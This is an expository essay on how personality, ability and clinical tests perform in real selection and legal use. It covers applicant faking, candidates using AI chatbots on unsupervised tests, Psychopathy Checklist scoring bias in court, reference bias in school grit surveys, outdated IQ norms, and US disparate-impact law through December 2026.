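In studies of instructed faking, volunteers answer a questionnaire honestly or as if they badly wanted a job. These studies show how much people can raise their scores, but not how much applicants do. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) combined 33 studies that compared job applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness and 0.11 higher on extraversion. These differences were smaller than those an earlier meta-analysis had found for instructed faking. The pattern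 differed for some jobs, such as sales, which suggests that applicants mainly exaggerate the traits they think the job requires.

But applicants might really be more conscientious than other people, so it is better to test the same people twice. Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, found 20 studies in which people answered once as applicants and once with little at stake. They scored moderately higher as applicants. In studies where the application came first, the difference was larger and people's rank order changed more between the two tests.

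Applicants also differ in how much they misreport. *Do applicants fake?* (2007) asked people who had applied for a job to complete the same inventory again, this time honestly. Between 30 and 50 per cent had raised their scores when applying, depending on how large a difference the study counted. If 40 per cent of applicants accounted for the entire average rise of 0.45 standard deviations in conscientiousness, they would have raised their own scores by about 1.1 standard deviations on average. They would then take many of the top places, as the coached candidates did in the railway example. This would matter less if people who can tell which answers a job calls for also tend to be good at the job.

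Repeated testing can make misreporting worse. Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr cite a 1994 study of a nuclear power plant that used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory to screen out psychologically unfit staff. People's profiles looked more normal each time they took the test, which made unfit staff harder to identify.

### Help from AI in unsupervised tests

Many employers let candidates take tests at home, where they can ask an AI chatbot for the answers. Chatbots do well on both ability and personality tests. In *Testing After ChatGPT*, Dabdoub and Pool compared the scores of large samples of real applicants before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Scores on two ability tests and a personality test changed very little, and the changes were not consistently up or down.

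In *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments*, Robie, Wingate and colleagues (2026) asked applicants whether they had used generative AI. In the third quarter of 2024, fewer than 3 per cent of 5,675 applicants reported using it alone, though up to 19 per cent reported combining it with other tools such as search engines. Reported use was higher in a second study of 3,356 applicants a year later. These figures are probably too low, since applicants have little to gain from admitting that they used AI.

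A stable average also doesn't rule out unfair results. If 3 per cent of applicants used AI and gained one standard deviation, the average would rise by only 0.03 of a standard deviation, which an employer would hardly notice. Yet those applicants would take about 8 per cent of the places if the employer accepted the top fifth.

Much wider use would create a different problem. If every candidate submitted the same model's answers, nobody would have an advantage, but the scores would no longer measure anything about the candidates. A uniform rise in scores preserves the candidates' ranking only if it adds to the effect of their own ability, and here the model would replace that ability. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, make a related point about job applications and pitches to investors. In their theoretical model, AI can increase or reduce an evaluator's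 mistakes, depending on how it changes experts' submissions compared with those of non-experts.

### Volunteers and real applicants

Laboratory researchers can randomly assign people to receive coaching, a reward or an instruction to fake, so they can be fairly sure what caused a rise in scores. But they can't offer a job for scoring well, so a student who fakes on request has no fear of being caught and no reason to worry about ending up in unsuitable work. Most of these experiments also have no job performance to compare with the scores, so they can't show whether coached or exaggerated scores predict it less accurately.

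Studies of real applicants have the opposite weakness, because candidates decide for themselves whether to come back or pay for coaching. The police recruits who returned after a rejection may have been more determined than those who gave up, and nobody knows how many of the candidates who succeeded the first time would have come back after a rejection. The experiments show that teaching can raise matrices scores by half a standard deviation or more, but an employer still has to find out how many of its own applicants have had such teaching.

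### Remedies

Based on Kulik's figures, parallel forms probably remove a little under half of the practice gain. Candidates can't reuse remembered answers, but they still benefit from what they have learned about the type of question.

Software can also generate new puzzles from a set of rules, so each candidate can have different ones and leaked answers are useless. But someone who has learned the rules can still apply them to every puzzle. The test's developers must also make sure that the new puzzles are equally hard, or some candidates will get an easier test.

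Another approach is to give everybody practice, which aims to make the rise in scores uniform instead of preventing it. The German Aerospace Center gives airline pilots free training software at least 20 days before their tests. The software selects or generates practice items as hard as the real ones, and the centre recommends 20 runs of each module. Hermes and colleagues studied 212 pilots who took the tests twice. Before the first assessment, 95 per cent had averaged at least eight runs per module. Pilots who had trained more scored higher on that assessment (a correlation of 0.27), but the amount of training before the second assessment was unrelated to scores on it. Pilots who had trained a lot before the first assessment also gained less from retesting, as one would expect if they had already learned most of what there was to learn.

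The average gain on retesting was still 0.37 standard deviations, so free training did not remove the advantage of having already taken the real test. The study had no untrained comparison group. The pilots also recorded their own training on a sheet submitted with their applications, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. The amount of training still correlated with first scores, so people with more spare time may have kept some advantage. Even so, free practice means that candidates don't have to buy it, and it is probably the most sensible remedy for a test whose rules are easy to teach.

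Some developers of personality questionnaires use forced-choice scales. A candidate has to choose between two equally attractive statements, such as "I keep my things in order" and "I stay calm under pressure", instead of rating how well each describes her, so she can't claim both. With simple scoring, however, each choice gives a point to one trait at the expense of another, so everybody ends up with the same total. The result shows whether she is more orderly than calm, but not whether she is more orderly than another candidate. More complex statistical models can recover some of the comparison between candidates. It is also hard to keep the statements equally attractive, because applicants for different jobs, such as sales and railway signalling, will want to exaggerate different traits.

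Employers can also warn candidates about the consequences of using AI. Robie and colleagues found that such a warning reduced the number who reported using it, although some may just have become less willing to admit it. A supervised test is a stronger check, and some employers use one to confirm the results of an earlier test taken at home. The first test gives candidates practice, so employers should expect honest candidates to score slightly higher on the second.

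## Field studies of research scales in official use

Scores can become misleading even when the people tested don't practise or fake, as applicants do. An expert, rather than the person being assessed, fills in the Psychopathy Checklist, and in court one of the two sides usually pays that expert.

### A psychopathy scale in court

The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed the Psychopathy Checklist to help researchers working with prisoners consistently identify psychopathy, a lasting pattern of callous, manipulative and impulsive behaviour. Courts and parole boards later began using it. *How reliable are Psychopathy Checklist-Revised scores in Canadian criminal trials?* (2015) reports widespread use of the revised edition, including in parole decisions and the civil commitment of "sexually violent predators". Civil commitment allows some American states to detain a sex offender for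 treatment after his sentence ends if a court finds him likely to offend again. Texas requires its evaluators to assess psychopathy in these cases, according to Palo Alto University's *Clinical Experience May Affect The Predictive Validity of the PCL-R*.

An evaluator reads the offender's records, usually interviews him, and rates him on 20 items that cover his whole life. Each item scores 0 if it does not apply to him, 1 if it applies to some extent and 2 if it clearly applies, so totals range from 0 to 40. *Predicting Institutional Violence*, a study in a Mexican prison, explains that 18 of the items fall under two factors, one covering interpersonal and emotional traits and the other social deviance. Psychopathy seems to be a matter of degree, but researchers often label people as psychopathic if they score above a cutoff. *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance*,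 a study of a treatment programme for sex offenders, gives a cutoff of 30 for ratings based on files and an interview, and about 25 for ratings based on files alone.

Suppose an offender wrote his victim an apology a week before his hearing. One evaluator sees some remorse in it and scores the "lack of remorse" item as 1. Another thinks he wrote it to impress the judge and scores the item as 2. If they differ by a point in the same direction on five items, their totals could be 27 and 32.

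Researchers measure agreement between evaluators with an intraclass correlation. It is 1 if the evaluators agree on every offender's score, and it falls towards 0 as their disagreements grow relative to the real differences between offenders. *Predicting Institutional Violence* reports 0.87 for research settings. In *Psychopathic traits and offender characteristics*, a Finnish study of adolescents who had killed, raters reached 0.90 on 20 reports after a workshop and several training sessions.

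Agreement in real cases varies much more, from 0.45 to above 0.90 in the studies that *Predicting Institutional Violence* cites. *Reliability of risk assessment measures used in sexually violent predator proceedings* (Miller, Kimonis and colleagues) found agreement of 0.60 for the Checklist and 0.78 for the Static-99, which mostly counts recorded facts such as previous convictions. According to Palo Alto University, agreement on the Checklist was only 0.39 when experts for opposing sides scored the same offenders.

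If scores have a standard deviation of 7, two evaluators typically differ by about 3.6 points on the same offender when the correlation between their scores is 0.87, and by about 7.7 points when it is 0.39. An offender who would average 26 over many evaluators would score 30 or higher less than one time in ten at the higher correlation, and about one time in four at the lower one.

Some of this drop may come from the offenders rather than the evaluators. A state tries to commit only offenders it already considers dangerous, so these men probably differ less from one another than ordinary prisoners do, which lowers the correlation as it did with the railway's applicants. But this would explain the whole fall from 0.87 to 0.39 only if the standard deviation shrank from 7 to about 3.2, which seems unlikely. It also would not explain why one side's scores are higher. *Do PCL-R Scores from State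 or Defense Experts Best Predict Future Misconduct* (Boccaccini, Turner and colleagues, 2012) cites an earlier study in which the state's experts scored the same offenders more than 0.83 standard deviations higher than the defence's experts did, a gap of nearly 6 points if the standard deviation is 7.

### The same files for both sides

A gap between opposing experts' scores in real cases doesn't prove that working for one side biases an expert. A defence lawyer might consult three experts and call only the one who gave the lowest score, or might hire experts known to be lenient.

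Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, ran an experiment in which lawyers did not choose the experts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that the researchers offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on the tests used in these cases, in exchange for agreeing to provide paid consultation. The researchers then gave 108 of these experts the same case files, deceiving some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

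Each expert scored four real offenders on the Checklist and on a version of the Static-99. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the bias was much larger on the Checklist, which is more subjective. This fits the lower agreement that Miller and colleagues found for the Checklist in real cases.

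The experts need not have been dishonest. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that being hired by one side makes experts feel part of a team, and that they may unconsciously give more weight to evidence that favors it. For example, an expert could easily interpret an apology in the file as supporting either side.

The Checklist's defenders can reply that these are faults in how people use it. *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance* calls it the gold standard for assessing psychopathy and cites research in which raters scored it reliably from good institutional files, even without an interview. The field studies with agreement above 0.90 show that scoring can also be reliable in official use. Training may help. Palo Alto University's *Evaluator Differences in PCL-R Scores Suggest Need for Training* describes a study of 558 Texas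 offenders whom 14 evaluators had assessed for civil commitment. Some evaluators scored consistently higher than others, even after the researchers adjusted for offenders' self-reported antisocial traits. The evidence of such differences was weaker among the 11 evaluators who had attended a workshop on the Checklist.

This is a reasonable defence against the charge of careless scoring. It is weaker against the charge of taking sides, because the experts in the experiment had just been to a workshop and drifted apart anyway. (Not all of them did: Murrie and colleagues write of an effect among "some forensic experts".)

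Defenders could also argue that raters can agree without being accurate. In another Texas study, graduate students who scored 80 committed offenders agreed closely with one another, but only poorly to moderately with the clinicians who had assessed the men. The students may have been more accurate, or they may have made the same mistakes as one another. To find out whose scores are more useful, researchers have to follow the offenders and see who reoffends or breaks the rules.

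One part of the Checklist was less reliable than the rest even before courts used it. The trained Finnish raters agreed at 0.92 on social deviance, much of which appears in official records, but only at 0.74 on the interpersonal and emotional factor. In research, such disagreements mostly add noise to an average, but courts use the score to help decide what happens to one person, and the evaluator who provides it knows which result the client wants.

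The experiment shows that working for one side can shift an expert's scores, but not how much of the gap in real trials comes from this effect and how much from lawyers choosing their experts. It also doesn't show which side's scores were further from those a neutral expert would have given. A state could find out by sending some real case files to additional experts who don't know which side is asking.

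### Grit scales and demanding schools

A self-report questionnaire involves no hired expert, but respondents must decide for themselves what counts as hard work. Grit is the tendency to keep up interest and effort toward long-term goals. Researchers measure it with statements such as "I finish whatever I begin", which people rate from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The psychologist Angela Duckworth and her colleagues developed the scale to study why some people achieve more than others.

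Schools became interested in grit and self-control because these traits predict success and seem easier to teach than intelligence. *Promise and Paradox* (West, Kraft and colleagues, 2016) describes how quickly official use followed. Some schools in the KIPP network of charter schools (publicly funded but independent of the local district) regularly gave each pupil a "Character Growth Card". In August 2013 the US Department of Education approved a plan by a group of California districts to judge schools partly on pupils' descriptions of themselves. Test-based results would count for 60 per cent of a school's rating, and measures of school climate and of social and emotional development would make up the rest. The districts committed to using social and emotional measures before they had chosen them.

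Duckworth and David Yeager warned against such uses in *Measurement Matters* (2015). Most existing measures of qualities like grit were designed for research (Carnegie Foundation summary). Duckworth and Yeager urged caution before using them to evaluate teachers, programmes and policies, or to diagnose individual children as deficient (AERA, *Researchers Urge Caution in Using Measures of Students’ "Non-Cognitive" Skills*, 2015). They thought researchers could work with flawed measures, since "perfectly unbiased, unfakeable, and error-free measures are an ideal, not a reality" (quoted in Education Week, 2015), but they did not want high-stakes decisions to depend on such measures. One danger was that teachers might, perhaps unintentionally, push pupils to misrepresent themselves so that the school looked better (KUER, 2015).

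A less obvious danger is reference bias, in which people answer honestly but judge themselves by different standards. Two pupils may each do an hour of homework a night, one among classmates who do three hours and the other among classmates who do none. Asked whether she is a hard worker, the first may answer "not much like me" and the second "very much like me".

### The evidence from Boston

West and colleagues gave questionnaires to pupils in 32 Boston schools and analysed data from 1,368 eighth graders, mostly aged 13 or 14. They compared the answers with how much each pupil's state test scores had improved since fourth grade. The figures in the table can be read roughly as correlations between the answers and gains in mathematics.

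| Trait | Pupils in the same school | All pupils | School averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.15 | 0.11 | −0.12 |
| Self-control | 0.13 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| Grit | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Growth mindset | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.66 |

Pupils who rated themselves higher on conscientiousness, self-control and grit made larger gains than others in the same school, but schools with higher average ratings on these traits did not. With only 32 schools, the first three figures in the last column are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The pattern was different for growth mindset, the belief that effort can improve intelligence. West and colleagues suggest that this is because the growth mindset questions are about beliefs, so pupils don't have to compare their behaviour with a standard.

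The contrast was sharpest at five popular charter schools with strict discipline. Their pupils had gained 0.67 standard deviations more in mathematics than pupils at ordinary district schools, but rated themselves 0.23 lower on self-control.

Families who choose a strict school may differ from other families, so West and colleagues used these schools' admission lotteries. They had questionnaires from 200 lottery applicants, 143 of whom had been offered a place. They estimated that each year at a charter school raised mathematics scores by 0.11 standard deviations but lowered self-rated self-control by 0.21 and grit by 0.12. In this small group, the lottery losers had started with better test scores than the winners, though the researchers adjusted for that.

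Either the schools weakened pupils' self-control, or they taught pupils to judge themselves more harshly. The second explanation fits the other evidence better. A year at one of these schools reduced absences by about 1.4 days, which would be odd if it also made pupils less disciplined. Charter pupils also rated their schools 4.5 out of 5 for high expectations, compared with 3.9 in district schools. But the lottery alone can't show which explanation is right, because pupils who win a place get new habits and new standards at the same time.

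The self-control scale was supposed to avoid this problem by having pupils report how often they had done specific things, such as interrupting other students, on a range from "almost never" to "at least once a day". The results still followed the same pattern. Pupils at a strict school may notice more of their own interruptions.

### Comparing what pupils say with what they do

Lira, O'Brien and colleagues (2022), in *Large studies reveal how reference bias limits policy applications of self-report measures*, tested the explanation more directly. They compared 206,589 pupils in 562 Mexican high schools, looking at those who had attended the same school in successive years. Pupils with better grades rated themselves grittier, but among pupils with the same grades, those whose schoolmates did better rated themselves less gritty.

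The second study used the class timetables of 21,818 pupils in a large American district. Pupils whose classmates had high grades rated themselves slightly lower on conscientiousness. The grades of schoolmates who shared no classes with them made no difference, as one would expect if pupils judge themselves against people they can watch at work. Pupils with high-achieving classmates also took "a lot of homework" to mean more hours than other pupils did.

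The third study followed 1,278 final-year pupils at 15 charter schools. Besides rating themselves, 802 of them did a computer task in which they could practise simple subtraction or switch to games and videos at any time. Within a school, pupils with higher self-rated grit were more likely to graduate from college within six years. Schools with higher average grit, however, had lower graduation rates. Solving more subtraction problems predicted higher graduation rates both within and between schools.

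Duckworth co-wrote both this article and the Boston study, so neither is independent of her 2015 warning. But she was testing her own scale and had little reason to want it to fail.

Lira and colleagues estimate that a pupil whose peers do one standard deviation better academically will rate herself 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations lower. This effect would matter little to a researcher comparing pupils in one school, where standards are fairly similar, but it matters a great deal when a district compares schools, because the real differences between school averages may be no larger. The grit scale was also rather unreliable for individual pupils, with a reliability of 0.64 in the Boston study. Averaging across a school mostly cancels out random errors, but it does not remove the effect of a standard that everyone in the school shares, however many pupils the district surveys.

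Lira and colleagues concede that their data are not experimental. For example, pupils with high standards may choose the same difficult classes rather than acquire those standards there. Lira and colleagues recommend experiments that change pupils' peer groups or standards, and a study that measures standards and behaviour in the same pupils.

They also consider ratings by teachers, who can compare each pupil with many more others than the pupils themselves can. These ratings might work well in research. But if a district used them to judge the school, teachers would have a stake in the result, much like the experts hired by one side in court.

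### Conscripts and old norms

A matrices puzzle has a right answer, so it doesn't matter who marks it or how hard-working a person's classmates are. But the total score still has to be compared with norms, which go out of date.

The Dutch armed forces gave 18-year-old men a Raven-type test for decades. James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, included the results in a 1987 comparison of many countries. According to Wikipedia's *Flynn effect*, Dutch conscripts gained 21 IQ points between 1952 and 1982. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so by the norms of 1952, the average young man of 1982 would have scored higher than about 92 per cent of people.

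These selection data were more useful to researchers than most. Conscription brings in young men whether or not they want to join, so a rise in their scores is less likely to reflect a change in who applies.

Flynn did not believe that the Dutch had become so much more intelligent in thirty years, because he argued that such a change should have produced a visible cultural renaissance. He concluded that the tests measured only a minor kind of "abstract problem-solving ability", though he later abandoned this view. Researchers have since proposed better nutrition, longer schooling and a more stimulating environment as causes of the rise in scores. Familiarity with tests probably explains only part of it, since retaking a test usually adds far less than 21 points.

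### Do equal scores still mean equal ability?

Whatever caused the gains, an employer or an army needs to know whether equal scores from 1952 and 1982 mean the same thing. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) examined this in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, using tests with several subtests. They used a statistical model in which a few underlying abilities produce the scores on all the subtests.

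Suppose that in the model, a rise of 1 standard deviation in reasoning ability raises scores by 0.8 on a puzzle subtest and by 0.6 on a verbal one. If reasoning ability has risen by 0.5 between two generations, puzzle scores should rise by 0.40 and verbal scores by 0.30. If puzzle scores have instead risen by 0.90, the extra 0.50 must come from something other than reasoning ability. Two people of equal ability, one from each generation, would then get different puzzle scores. A test is measurement invariant if two such people would get the same score.

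Wicherts and colleagues applied the method to five sets of data. Three were Dutch, including adults' scores on the Wechsler intelligence test from 1967 and 1999. The other two came from earlier studies in Estonia and Denmark. Measurement invariance failed in all five. Some but not all of the subtests were biased in the way the example describes, so the gains could not simply be increases in the abilities that the tests were meant to measure.

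Part of the gains could still be real. The analysis also didn't include the conscripts' matrices scores that Flynn had used. A matrices test yields a single total, so researchers would need the answers to individual puzzles to do the same kind of analysis. Still, five failures out of five make it unsafe to assume that equal matrices scores from different decades mean equal ability.

### A cut score that nobody updates

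Suppose the railway keeps its cut score of 29 and its original norms (an average of 24 and a standard deviation of 6) for thirty years. At first, about 20 per cent of the people the norms represent would pass. The table shows what happens if scores rise by 3 IQ points (1.2 puzzles) a decade, the usual estimate for the United States, or by 7 (2.8 puzzles), as in the Netherlands.

| Age of the norms | Average score, slower rise | Share passing | Average score, Dutch rise | Share passing |
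|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 24.0 | 20% | 24.0 | 20% |
| 10 years | 25.2 | 26% | 26.8 | 36% |
| 20 years | 26.4 | 33% | 29.6 | 54% |
| 30 years | 27.6 | 41% | 32.4 | 71% |

If scores rose at the Dutch rate for thirty years, the railway would still tell an applicant who scored 29 that she had done better than 80 per cent of people, when she had done better than only about 29 per cent of her contemporaries. The British forces made a similar mistake over a much shorter period when they graded 18-year-olds by norms from older men.

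Old norms can also cause a test to miss people who need attention. Suppose an army sends every man with an IQ below 70 for further examination. With new norms, it would examine about 2,300 of every 100,000 men. If everyone's score rose by 21 points and the norms stayed the same, it would examine only about 30.

Taking the 40 highest scorers instead of using a fixed cut score avoids these problems, but it may still be unfair if applicants differ widely in age. A man of 50 grew up when scores were lower, so he may lose his place to a younger applicant who reasons no better but grew up with more puzzles of this kind.

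Test norms start to go out of date as soon as developers collect them, whatever the test is for. A researcher who compares volunteers tested in the same month may never notice. But if a railway or an army uses the same test and cut score for decades, slow changes in the population will change whom it accepts.

The railway could measure the rise by testing a new reference group, but that wouldn't show whether to raise the cut score. If young people have become better at learning signalling to the same extent, a score of 29 still identifies people who can pass the course, and the railway has more of them to choose from. If they have only become better at puzzles, a trainee who scores 29 today is weaker than one who scored 29 thirty years ago. The railway's records would be a poor guide, because the course, the examiners and the schools have all changed since. The railway could better check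 this by giving trainees from different generations the same course and examination now and comparing those with equal puzzle scores, although older trainees might also learn more slowly because of their age.

The railway also cannot just add a few points to the cut score every decade, because scores do not rise at a steady rate. Danish conscripts gained 3 IQ points a decade between 1959 and 1979 but only about 1.5 points between 1988 and 1998, and they had lost that later gain by 2004.

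## The legal record: what courts and regulators ask of a selection test

Professional standards put the burden of proof on an organisation that adopts a test for a new purpose. These standards are not legally binding on their own, but in the United States, people denied a job because of a test have been able to sue since 1971 if the test excludes one racial group much more than another, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The employer then has to justify the test. Courts do not require this of a psychologist who gives the same questions to volunteers. In 2025 and 2026, the federal government tried to make the employer's burden much lighter.

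### Griggs v. Duke Power

The Duke Power Company ran a generating station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until July 1965, the company openly confined Black employees to the Labor department, where the highest-paid jobs paid less than the lowest-paid jobs in the other four departments. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned racial discrimination in employment, took effect on 2 July 1965. The same day, the company began to require two aptitude tests and a high-school diploma from new recruits to any department except Labor.

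That September it also let existing employees without a diploma transfer to the better departments if they passed the same two tests. These were the Wonderlic Personnel Test, a short test of general intelligence, and the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test, versions of which had also been used in British wartime selection. The company set both cut scores near the national median for high-school graduates. About half of all graduates would have failed, so the tests were a stricter requirement than the diploma they replaced. The cut scores had no known connection with the work.

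Thirteen of the Black employees sued. The Supreme Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, cites census figures for North Carolina, where 34 per cent of white men and 12 per cent of Black men had finished high school by 1960. It also cites a separate case in which 58 per cent of white candidates and 6 per cent of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett. The Court attributed such differences to the inferior education Black people had received in segregated schools. The opinion does not report how many people failed the tests at Draper.

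Two lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The company also relied on a clause in Title VII that allows employers to use "any professionally developed ability test" unless they design, intend or use it to discriminate. The Senate had voted down an earlier version of that clause after supporters of the Act objected that it would protect any professionally designed test, good or bad. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for a unanimous Court, concluded that the clause covered only tests related to the job, and that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". If a requirement excludes Black applicants and the employer cannot show that it relates to job performance, it is illegal whatever the employer intended.

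Duke Power offered no evidence that its requirements were related to job performance. A vice president testified that the company adopted them because it thought they would generally improve the workforce. White employees hired before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs satisfactorily. Among white employees promoted between July 1965 and November 1966, the share without a diploma was almost the same as in the white workforce as a whole.

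These employees were a rough version of the unselected comparison group that Vernon and Parry wanted. Their record is good evidence against the diploma rule but weaker evidence against the tests, because they had not taken the tests and the successful employees might have passed. The Court decided that the company had to produce evidence for its test. It did not find that Wonderlic scores fail to predict performance in a power station, and a company with a sound study could have gone on using the same test.

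### The four-fifths rule

In August 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies issued common rules in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (EEOC, 1978). Under these Guidelines, an employer discriminates if it uses an unvalidated selection procedure that has an adverse impact on a racial, ethnic or sex group.

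To detect adverse impact, agencies compare the share of applicants that an employer accepts from each group. If one group's rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the difference as adverse impact, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). Suppose 80 people from one group and 40 from another apply to the railway, which accepts 48 of the first group and 12 of the second. The acceptance rates are 60 and 30 per cent. The second rate is half the first, well below four-fifths, so the railway would have to justify using its puzzles.

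The ratio doesn't show whether a gap could be due to chance. With 120 applicants, chance would produce a gap this wide well under one time in a hundred. If the railway had accepted 6 of 10 applicants from one group and 3 of 10 from the other, the ratio would also be 0.5, but chance would produce a gap at least that wide more than a third of the time.

The ratio also depends on the cut score. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, rates of 60 and 30 per cent imply that the groups' averages differ by about 0.78 standard deviations. If the railway moved the cut score, the ratio would change even though this difference stayed the same.

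| First group accepted | Second group accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69% | 0.77 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 2% | 0.20 |

Adverse impact is therefore a property of a particular use of a test. If a researcher gave the puzzles to the same 120 people without accepting or rejecting anybody, there would be no ratio to calculate.

### Three ways to validate a test

An employer whose test has an adverse impact can defend it with any of three kinds of evidence. Evidence of criterion-related validity shows that scores predict or correlate significantly with important parts of the work. Evidence of content validity shows that the test is a representative sample of the job. Evidence of construct validity shows that the test measures a trait and that the trait matters for doing the job well.

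Content validity can justify a typing test for typists, because typing is part of the job. It can't justify using a borrowed research test of pattern completion to select signallers, because their job doesn't involve completing patterns of shapes. Construct validity requires an employer to prove both that the test measures a particular trait and that the trait matters for the job. Most employers with a borrowed research test would therefore probably prefer to correlate its scores with performance ratings or examination marks. But a small firm may not find a statistically significant correlation even if the test is useful. If the true correlation is 0.25, a study of 50 employees has only about a 40% chance of finding a significant one.

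The Guidelines also require extensive documentation. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, counts 34 essential items for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. These items include any correction for unreliability or range restriction, which psychologists still argue about, so an employer that quotes a corrected coefficient must disclose the adjustment.

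### A clinical inventory in a promotion test

Steven, Michael and Christopher Karraker were brothers who worked for Rent-A-Center, a chain that rents out furniture and appliances. Employees who wanted promotion had to take nine tests of mathematics, language, interests and personality. These included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which was created to help diagnose psychiatric disorders and whose scales include depression, paranoia and mania. The company scored all nine tests together and would not consider anyone for promotion who had more than 12 "weighted deviations", which ruled out all three brothers.

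The plaintiffs in *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005) sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which restricts medical examinations by employers. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether the inventory was a medical examination. Rent-A-Center argued that it was not, because no psychologist had interpreted the answers and the company had used a vocational scoring method instead of the clinical one. The company said the depression scale picked up only everyday moods, and an applicant might score high because he had lost his keys that morning.

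The judges questioned why a company would turn down an employee for being sad on the day of the test. They reasoned that the inventory either was a very poor predictor of who would make a good manager or measured more than mood. A person with paranoid personality disorder would probably score high on the paranoia scale under either scoring method, and could lose a promotion because of it. The court classed the inventory as a medical examination because it was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness and harmed the prospects of people who had one, and held that the company had broken the law.

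A clinician who gives a patient these questions is using the inventory as intended. When Rent-A-Center included them in a promotion test, it was conducting an illegal medical examination. The court judged the inventory by its design and effects, and did not accept that a new purpose and scoring method made it a different kind of test.

The ruling did not depend on the inventory's accuracy, and the court did not decide whether the 502 answers had anything to do with managing a store. Rent-A-Center could have argued that the inventory was related to the job, but it chose not to because it wanted a clear ruling that the Act did not apply at all. Both sides also agreed that the tests counted as pre-employment tests, and at that stage the Act forbids even an accurate medical examination.

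### The case against the doctrine, and for it

In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court created the doctrine called disparate-impact liability. In 1989 the Court made it harder for employees to win by leaving them with the burden of persuasion even after the employer had offered a justification. Congress reversed that change in 1991 and wrote the doctrine into Title VII. An employee must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The employee can still win by proving that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

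The Office of Legal Counsel objects that the disparate-impact doctrine pushes employers to hire by race. In its main example, the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave an examination for promotions, and white firefighters did better than others. The department threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. In 2009 the Supreme Court held in *Ricci v. DeStefano* that the department had discriminated against the white firefighters by doing so.

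The railway in the earlier example would have this incentive. With 60 places to fill, it could raise its ratio above 0.8 by taking six more people from the second group and six fewer from the first, which would cost much less than a validation study. But choosing those twelve people by race would also be illegal, as the New Haven case showed. The department lost because it had no strong evidence that the examination would have exposed it to liability, so the law already gave employers a reason to examine a test before discarding its results.

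Defenders of disparate-impact liability think it improves selection. According to the National Women's Law Center (NWLC), in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability*, it has led employers to evaluate their own criteria more rigorously. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, wants the government to ask whether any screening device, including AI software, measures what the job requires. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, she warns that such software can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain. A rule that required proof of intent would do little to prevent such rejections. It would not have helped the employees at Draper either, since two courts found no bad intent even though the company had introduced its tests on the day the Act took effect.

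The Office of Legal Counsel would keep the doctrine only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. It would have courts presume that aptitude tests, high-school graduation requirements, SAT scores and background checks are related to the job. An employer would then have to show only that they are a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. This presumption would cover both of the requirements that Duke Power lost over in *Griggs*, its aptitude tests and its high-school graduation requirement. The opinion explains *Griggs* by citing the plant's segregation and the timing of the tests, which the Office considers signs of a serious risk of intentional discrimination.

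The presumption has some support for ability tests, which on average predict performance to some degree across many jobs. But that average cannot justify a particular cut score for a particular job, and Duke Power's cut score was the weakest part of its case. Research on ability tests also cannot support a presumption about background checks. The stronger complaint is that the Guidelines call for more documentation than many small employers could reasonably produce. Simpler standards for small employers would address that complaint without excusing a company that has never checked whether its test works.

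### The position in December 2026

On 23 April 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability, directing agencies to give its enforcement low priority and to review pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments that relied on it (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity*, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory. On 9 June 2026, in an opinion requested by the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the validation rules in the Guidelines were unlawful. The government now presumed that aptitude tests were job-related, although nobody had collected new data on any test.

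The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed the Guidelines from its hiring rules effective 31 July, though agencies must still use job-related procedures, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC planned to rescind its copy in November, effective January 2027, and the proposal went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rule seems to have appeared as of early December, so the Guidelines probably remain in effect.

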